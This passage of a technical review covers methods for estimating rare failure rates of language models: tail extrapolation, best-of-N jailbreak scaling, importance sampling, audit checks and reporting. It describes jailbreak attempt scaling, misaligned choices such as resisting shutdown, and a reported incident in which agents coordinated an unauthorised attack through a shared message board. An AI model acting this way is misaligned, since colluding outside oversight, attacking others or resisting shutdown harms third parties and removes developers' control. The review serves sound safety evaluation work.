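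On the same line, about 1 in 51,000 queries have a failure rate above 1%, and about 1 in 2.4 billion have a rate above 50%. Averaging the rates along the line gives a population failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, if we ignore the safest 99% of queries. The aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one failure, is then 12% for 100,000 queries and 73% for a million, although the worst of those million queries probably fails less than a tenth of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high when no single query is very dangerous.

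About 90% of that population rate comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so averaging the rates of 1,000 queries would usually give an estimate several times too low. Most of the estimate comes from extrapolation, so its accuracy depends on the line staying straight beyond the sampled queries.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory studies the largest values in big samples. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of the maximum converges after rescaling, it approaches one of three forms. The Fréchet form comes from heavy tails, where extreme values are relatively common. The Weibull form comes from tails with a fixed upper limit. The Gumbel form comes from many distributions in between, including the normal and the exponential.

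For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the chance of exceeding a high value $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log S\approx-\psi/\beta+\mu/\beta$, which is the straight line in step 4.

Jones and colleagues suggest why these scores in particular might have a Gumbel tail. As a language model trains for longer, the logarithm of its average loss, $-\log p$ of the correct text, falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the training effort. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so the same pattern might appear. This is an analogy, so the main support for the method must come from its results.

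The theorem also does not guarantee that a straight line fitted to the log survival curve around 1 in 1,000 will be accurate at one in a million. Normally distributed scores have a Gumbel limit for their maximum, but their log survival curve bends downwards. A line through the standard normal distribution's 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values, 2.33 and 3.09, predicts a one-in-a-million value of 5.38, but the true value is 4.75. The Gumbel limit means only that the curve looks straighter over a fixed distance as samples grow.

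### Tests on misuse and misaligned choices

To test forecasts of misuse, Jones and colleagues used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the researchers removed any that contained a key word from the answer. In most tests, a failure meant producing one specific harmful sentence or its key word, because the rate of either can be calculated exactly from token probabilities. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

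A second set of tests used questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. These tests varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, using about 100,000 different prompts. The rate was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of the ten worst. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten:

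| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method had a smaller error in every row, but an average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 47. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% covers the same tests as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Some of those errors may not matter, because the probability of one exact sentence can be so small that mistaking $10^{-30}$ for $10^{-34}$ wouldn't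 change any decision.

Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail forecast's average worst-query error from 2.02 to 1.34 orders of magnitude, while the baseline barely improved. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a perfect $Q(n)$ would be below the true maximum 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts tend to be high, which is usually the safer direction.

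The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because many system prompts already made the misaligned answer fairly likely, which left less room for the rate to grow. On all the questions, the forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no evaluation prompt had a rate above 50%, the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined rates over random sets of ten questions, the forecasts and the baseline performed about equally well.

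The most realistic test sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest rate in the evaluation would stay the highest gave an error of about a factor of 3. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the rate passed 50% only at deployment scale.

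Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red team's budget. To find the single most effective query, the team could generate many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100. A red team could therefore get some benefit from forecasts too rough to serve as failure rates.

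### How much ten points can settle

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, but they give no uncertainty intervals. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, raising or lowering the slope by that much, while keeping the measured rate at 1,000 queries fixed, changes the forecast for a million queries from 0.065 to 0.16 or 0.017.

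The tests extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger set. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But an error in the slope affects the forecast more the further the line extends, and a bend that is invisible over two orders of magnitude could matter over six. The tests also draw evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they don't cover changes in what users ask.

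Estimating rates by sampling adds another error. If 1,000 queries all have a true rate of 1% and the evaluator samples 100 outputs from each, the highest measured rate will probably be 5% or 6%. Choosing the ten highest measurements therefore selects queries whose rates were overestimated by chance as well as dangerous ones. An evaluator can fix this by sampling fresh outputs from the selected queries and calculating their rates from those outputs alone.

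An obvious response to doubts about the Gumbel assumption is to estimate the tail's shape from the data. The usual tool is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a high threshold by more than $y$, given that a value exceeds it at all, is

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The shape parameter $\xi$ is 0 for the straight line, positive for heavier tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested estimates of $\xi$ on the toxicity of four language models' outputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change $\xi$ by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in $\xi$ takes about 1,570 values above the threshold.

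Ten values are far too few to estimate the shape $\xi$ reliably. Zhou's large-sample formula would give a standard error of about 0.3, and the true error is probably larger. In the worked example, with the same rate and slope at 1,000 queries, the forecast for a million queries is 0.86 if $\xi$ is 0.3 and 0.004 if $\xi$ is −0.3. The Gumbel assumption ($\xi = 0$) therefore has a large effect on the forecast, and a small evaluation can't test it.

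Zhou's final results offer the assumption some indirect support. The raw toxicity scores, which lie between 0 and 1, seemed to have very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed those limits, the estimated shape parameters were between −0.18 and 0, close to Gumbel. But these scores were for single outputs, and failure rates for a fixed prompt could behave differently.

### When the evaluation misses a kind of query

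Schwarzer and Niekum provide the most direct check on the forecast of the highest rates. They split its error into three parts. The first is noise from the random choice of evaluation queries, which tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale its average rarity is about 1 in 1,800. The ten points are therefore more spread out in rarity than the method assumes, so the fitted line overstates how quickly risk rises. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tend to be too high. Using other values in step 3 can remove the bias but not the noise.

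The second source of error is curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The third is a dangerous kind of query that occurs in deployment but is too rare to appear in the evaluation. Suppose most queries follow the line in the worked example, but one in 10,000 is of another kind with a failure rate of 30%. A 1,000-query evaluation has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case it would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.017 for 100,000 queries. The true risk is at least 0.3, because about ten of those 100,000 queries will be of the dangerous kind. The population failure rate is also more than 20 times its forecast value.

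Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real prompts. Using WildChat conversations marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment only about eight times as large.

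I think the difference from Jones and colleagues' results comes mainly from the queries. For each misuse question, one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, so they were less likely to include a rare and unusually dangerous kind. Real users send many kinds of request. An evaluator forecasting real traffic should probably give more weight to the WildChat result, even though the failure it measured was much simpler than most harmful behaviour.

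A less ambitious method, from Angell and colleagues, does not assume a tail shape. It estimates the chance that none of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ by raising the share of evaluation queries with measured rates at or below $\tau$ to the power $n$. If 2 of 1,000 evaluation queries exceed $\tau$, the estimated chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does is 86%. They tested the method on 7,725 queries, using 30% for evaluation and the rest as the deployment. When $\tau$ is above the highest measured rate, the estimated chance of exceeding it is zero, so the method can't replace extrapolation when the deployment is much larger than the evaluation.

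Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error on simulated deployments. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A model can also become more predictable by failing more, so training needs a safeguard against this. Without one, the highest probability of revealing the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Training also requires deployment-sized sets of queries, so it suits developers who expect to make many forecasts from small evaluations.

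### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker can also send one harmful request many times, perhaps with small changes, until the model complies. This is called best-of-N jailbreaking. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the share of requests still unbroken after $k$ attempts is the average chance that all $k$ fail:

$$U(k)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[(1-p)^k\right].$$

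The chance that a single request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but earlier studies found that the average over many requests follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. If the requests' chances of breaking on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $U(k)$ is $1/(k+1)$, so about 9% of requests survive 10 attempts and 1% survive 100. A single request with a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt has a 35% chance of surviving 10 attempts but a 0.003% chance of surviving 100. The average falls more slowly because the survivors are increasingly the requests with very low rates.

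Schaeffer and colleagues prove that $U(k)$ falls like $k^{-b}$ if the density of rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. Repeated-attempt forecasts therefore depend on the most resistant requests, while Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on the most dangerous ones, so a good fit at one end of the distribution is weak evidence about the other end.

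Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They fit a Beta distribution to the rates, using the number of successes for each request, and extend the unbroken share from $n$ attempts to $N$:

$$U(N)\approx U(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the Beta distribution's first parameter. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. In their tests, they used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks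 on a single attempt can therefore rank them incorrectly for a persistent attacker.

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. In Biroli's model, the rates are roughly log-normal across requests, so very low rates are less common than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent grows with the number of attempts. With the values fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent is about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. Extending the power law from 100 attempts predicts that 3.7% of requests remain unbroken after 10,000, while Biroli's formula predicts 0.4%. At 1,000 attempts the predictions are 12% and 7%, so it is hard to distinguish the two models with tests that stop there. Biroli fitted the log-normal model with up to 100 variations of each request and reports that its predictions held at 10,000, for open models of up to 9 billion parameters.

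The unbroken share can also fall faster than any power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that success grows as a power law without an attack but crosses over to exponential growth with one. An attack can remove the highly resistant requests that slow the average decline. If every request has at least a 10% chance of success per attempt, fewer than 1% should remain unbroken after 44 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly explain that Llama 3 8B showed no power law because every request in the test succeeded within the allowed attempts. Biroli argues that the crossover could simply come from using a finite set of requests, since the hardest one eventually determines the result.

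Grading errors can matter as much as the choice of curve, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. A forecast fitted to the first grader's labels would mostly extrapolate how often answers lack refusal phrases rather than how often they are harmful.

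## Choosing a method, checking the estimate and reporting it

If the budget covers enough rollouts to expect about ten failures, the evaluator should sample directly and count them, because this requires the fewest assumptions. When failures are too rare for that, the choice of method depends mainly on what the evaluator can observe or calculate.

| What the evaluator has | Usable method | Main assumption | Typical error |
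|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Direct sampling, or weighted sampling from a logged pool | Future uses resemble the sampled ones | Gives only an upper bound if nothing fails, and goes wrong when traffic or the software environment changes |
| A computable input density | Importance sampling over inputs | The proposal reaches every important kind of failure, and the density matches real use | Too low, or zero if the search finds nothing |
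| Output probabilities | Importance sampling over outputs, using a steered or retrained copy of the model | The copy produces the same kinds of failure as the original | Too low when the copy rarely produces one kind |
| Two model versions | Extrapolation through mixtures of the two, such as ALE | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Too high if most rollouts already fail where the evaluator measures, too low if some failures don't respond to the mixing |
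| A graded severity score | Splitting | The score rises before every important kind of failure | Too low when the early rounds discard the cases that lead to failure |

Methods that use output probabilities or two model versions usually estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt. The evaluator then has to average these rates over many prompts or extend them to a larger deployment with a forecast like Jones and colleagues'.

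A developer who has just fine-tuned a model may have everything in the table except an input density. The best method then depends on how many forms the failure can take. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting with a graded pilot was slightly more accurate than extrapolation on short expressions, where failures take one form. The median errors were factors of 1.19 and 1.36, respectively. On whole functions, which can fail in several ways, the two methods had about equal typical errors, but the reweighted estimates were much more scattered.

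The choice of method also depends on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. If they use one, they should report this tendency, because readers who don't know about it might add a safety margin to an estimate that already allows for one.

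### Five checks

The evaluator should finalize the method's settings before running these checks, because adjusting a method until it passes shows only that it fits the cases used for the adjustment.

The first check is to use the method to estimate a failure rate high enough to measure directly, then compare the two results. The evaluator can get a higher rate by loosening the definition of failure or using an earlier, less safe version of the model. A direct sample with about 100 failures is enough to expose an error of 30% or more. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy for RareTrap only at the rates where they ran this check. The check can't detect a problem that appears only at lower rates, such as a type of failure that accounts for a small share of failures when they are common but most of them when they are rare.

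A method can also pass because two errors cancel. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the errors from the software environment and from changes in traffic were sometimes in opposite directions.

**The evaluator can repeat the estimate with an independent proposal**, for example one built by prompting a model to misbehave instead of steering its activations. If the two estimates differ by much more than their sampling errors, at least one proposal probably has poor coverage, more likely the one with the lower estimate. Both estimates have to use the same input distribution, so a RareTrap run with a different surrogate doesn't count as a repeat.

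Two proposals can still miss the same failures, even if they use models from different providers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. It concludes that a set of models may be less diverse than its number of providers suggests.

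Besides calculating the effective sample size, the evaluator should **read the failures with the largest weights**, because one grading mistake among them could account for most of the estimate. For one of Reichherzer and colleagues' YAML tasks, a single failure dominated the reweighted estimate, which was 11 times too high. The 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 52 times the direct count, so the evaluator could at least have seen that the estimate was imprecise.

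The weights don't show whether failures are missing from the sample. On the encryption task where the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low, the 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the rollouts already collected, so they can't account for a kind of failure that those rollouts didn't contain.

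**An evaluator can test a method by having a colleague plant failures of known frequency.** Suppose 40 of 10 million logged prompts mention a particular village. The colleague wraps the model in a program that returns a failing response to half of these prompts, which adds 2 in a million to the failure rate. The evaluator, who doesn't know about the village, then runs the usual method and should get an estimate about 2 in a million higher than without the program. If the method finds all of 20 different planted failures, the 95% lower bound on the share of such failures it finds is 86%.

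An evaluator can use a program outside the model to test the search and the grader, but not steering or ALE, because changing the model's activations or logits doesn't affect the program. To test those methods, the evaluator has to train the failure into the model and measure its true frequency with a large direct count.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested automated auditors on 74 scientific results with planted faults and 74 clean ones. A rule-based checker caught all 49 faults in which the files contradicted one another, but none of the 25 in which the files consistently repeated a false number. If the researchers had planted only contradictions, the checker would have looked perfect. A language model that read each result four times caught 23 of the 25 faults that the checker missed, but it also flagged 12 of the 74 clean results. With so many false positives, it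 could not be used to count rare failures without manual review.

Planted faults can also be too easy to find. *CatchBench* (2026) put one fault into each of 188 real runs by coding agents. A simple diagnostic located all 188 and flagged none of the clean versions. The researchers treated this perfect score as evidence of a flaw in their benchmark, a sign that the planting had left traces. In *CrossAudit* (2026), a trial with 43 planted defects, a configuration mistake exposed the answer key, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the auditors had worked blind.

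These tests measured whether an auditor finds a fault, not whether an estimator recovers a known low rate, so they only indirectly support using the check on failure rates. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) also points out that the evaluator has to know which faults to plant. A good result is therefore weak evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

**Comparing estimators with different assumptions can reveal errors.** If ALE's extrapolated and reweighted estimates disagree, for example, a modest direct sample may show which is more accurate. If the estimates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, seeing no failures in 3,000 rollouts would be strong evidence against the higher one. Agreement is less informative, because both estimates can miss the same kind of failure.

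### Combining prompt and output estimates

To get a population rate from fixed-prompt rates, the evaluator can divide prompts into groups, estimate each group's share of real traffic from logs, and measure the average fixed-prompt rate on prompts drawn at random from each group. Suppose the results are:

| Prompt group | Share of uses | Average fixed-prompt rate | Contribution to the population rate |
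|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.9 | $10^{-8}$ | $0.09\times10^{-7}$ |
| Sensitive topics | 0.099 | $10^{-6}$ | $0.99\times10^{-7}$ |
| Requests for dangerous help | 0.001 | $10^{-4}$ | $1.00\times10^{-7}$ |
| Total | 1 | | $2.08\times10^{-7}$ |

The population failure rate is about $2.1\times10^{-7}$, or 21 failures in 100 million uses. The riskiest group accounts for 0.1% of the prompts but nearly half of the failures.

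The table also shows where more testing would help. If the true rate for dangerous requests is anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, the total is between 1.4 and 4.1 in 10 million. If the true rate for ordinary requests is ten times the estimate, the total rises by only 39%, but if it is a hundred times the estimate, the total is more than five times as high. The evaluator therefore needs only a rough estimate for ordinary requests, but has to be confident that the true rate is not far higher.

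Each average has to cover many prompts because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change a prompt's failure rate by orders of magnitude. If all the failures in the group of dangerous requests come from 1 in 100 of those requests, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of the requests that cause failures.

Software testers use the same sum. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies it to existing tests that don't match real use, weighting each input class's results by how often that class should occur. This corrects for having too many tests of one class, but not for unrepresentative tests within a class.

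### When the input distribution shifts

Suppose the share of dangerous requests rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the share of ordinary requests falls from 0.9 to 0.891. The failure rate becomes

$$0.891\times10^{-8}+0.099\times10^{-6}+0.01\times10^{-4}\approx1.1\times10^{-6}.$$

This is more than five times the original rate, although the model hasn't changed and only 0.9% of the traffic has moved.

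Adaptive attackers cause this kind of shift. They repeat the prompts that work and drop the rest, so traffic moves towards the prompts with the highest failure rates. They can also shift traffic within a group. If they find a prompt that succeeds once in 100 attempts and it grows to 0.1% of traffic, it adds $10^{-5}$ to the overall failure rate, nearly 50 times the original total. An estimate from last month's logs can't include this, because the attackers hadn't yet found the prompt.

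It therefore helps to publish the rate for each group as well as the total. A developer can then monitor each group's share of use after release and recalculate the total without retesting the model, as long as the prompts within each group haven't changed much. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) updates its risk estimates in this way. After $t$ tests of a class without a failure, it estimates the class's failure probability as $1/(t+2)$. If the class's share of use then grows tenfold, keeping the class's contribution to the risk the same takes about ten times as many tests without a failure.

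Recent data should also help. OpenAI sampled from a long period of past traffic for its deployment simulations, but later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### When failures are dependent

If failures are independent, an expected count of 21 means there will usually be between 12 and 30. But if each initial failure sets off 699 others, the same expected count means an average of 0.03 incidents of 700 failures each, which gives a 97% chance of no failures and a 3% chance of 700 or more. A developer who had planned for 21 separate failures would be badly prepared for either outcome. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a paper on GPT-OSS and Gemma, describes its expected counts as a first approximation that assumes independent events.

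The average can also be wrong if agents influence one another in deployment but the evaluator tests them separately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

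Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an attack when tested alone. For 1,200 agents, the expected number of attackers is 0.012. If an agent that attacks draws in 699 others, the expected number is 700 times higher, about 8.4. Testing single agents would not reveal this difference, so the evaluator would have to run whole groups and count each group as one trial. If 100 groups of 1,200 agents ran without a joint attack, the upper bound on the chance of one would be 3% per group, even though the test included 120,000 agents.

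Failures can also be dependent without communication. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, grades each task with several checks. For all 15 models, failed checks were concentrated in fewer tasks than independent failures would have been. For several leading models, this remained true when the researchers compared tasks of similar difficulty, at least for easy and intermediate tasks.

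Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates also applies to adding a second model as a safeguard. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.6%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because with 17 cases the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Still, measuring pairs seems to miss some shared causes of failure.

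Evaluators can at least check that their own test runs don't affect one another. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, audited its test environment twice and gave each run its own random seed before treating repeated runs as independent. If runs may still be correlated, evaluators can use the cautious analysis in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). They state a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and use the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

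### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a failure rate without knowing how the evaluator got it. A report should state:

- **Input distribution:** the product, users, languages and dates that the sample represents, and the kinds of use it leaves out.
- **Failure definition:** a rule precise enough for someone else to grade the same rollouts.
- **Grader error:** the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate, and any correction for them.
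- **Sampling method:** the number of different prompts, the rollouts per prompt, the model's settings and any proposal distribution.
- **Interval:** the range, and which errors it includes. Most intervals cover only sampling error.
- **Validated range:** the lowest rate at which the method agreed with a direct count.
- **Untested regions:** the inputs, tools and kinds of failure that the evaluation could not have covered.

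The report should also list any changes made after the evaluator saw the results, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5.4 forecasts. OpenAI tested whether deployment simulation beat a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts, and got a p-value of 0.006 (the chance of an advantage at least that large if the two were equally good). It then found a coding error that had made the baseline look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value to 0.047. OpenAI published both figures and warned against treating the corrected one as confirmation.

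For the example with three prompt groups, a misleading report might read: "In 50,000 rollouts, the model gave dangerous instructions at a rate of only 1 in 5 million." The rate is close to the estimate, but the wording implies that it was counted directly. Even with no failures, 50,000 direct rollouts would only bound the rate below about 1 in 17,000. The sentence also omits the input distribution, so a reader could apply the figure to attackers or to a different product.

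A sound report of the same result would be longer:

> For English text prompts like those logged in August 2026, we estimate 2.1 failures per 10 million uses. A failure is a response that two trained reviewers judged usable for causing serious harm. We combined fixed-prompt rates for three groups of prompts, using importance sampling within each group. If our rate for the riskiest group is wrong by a factor of three, the total is between 1.4 and 4.1 per 10 million. The method agreed with direct counts at rates down to 1 in 100,000. About half of the estimate comes from prompts with lower rates, where we could not check the method. Our grader caught 54 of 60 planted failures, and we corrected the estimate for the failures it misses. Reviewers confirmed every flagged response. Each additional 0.1% of traffic that moves to the riskiest group would add about 1 failure per 10 million uses. We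 did not test images, attached files, long conversations or groups of agents.
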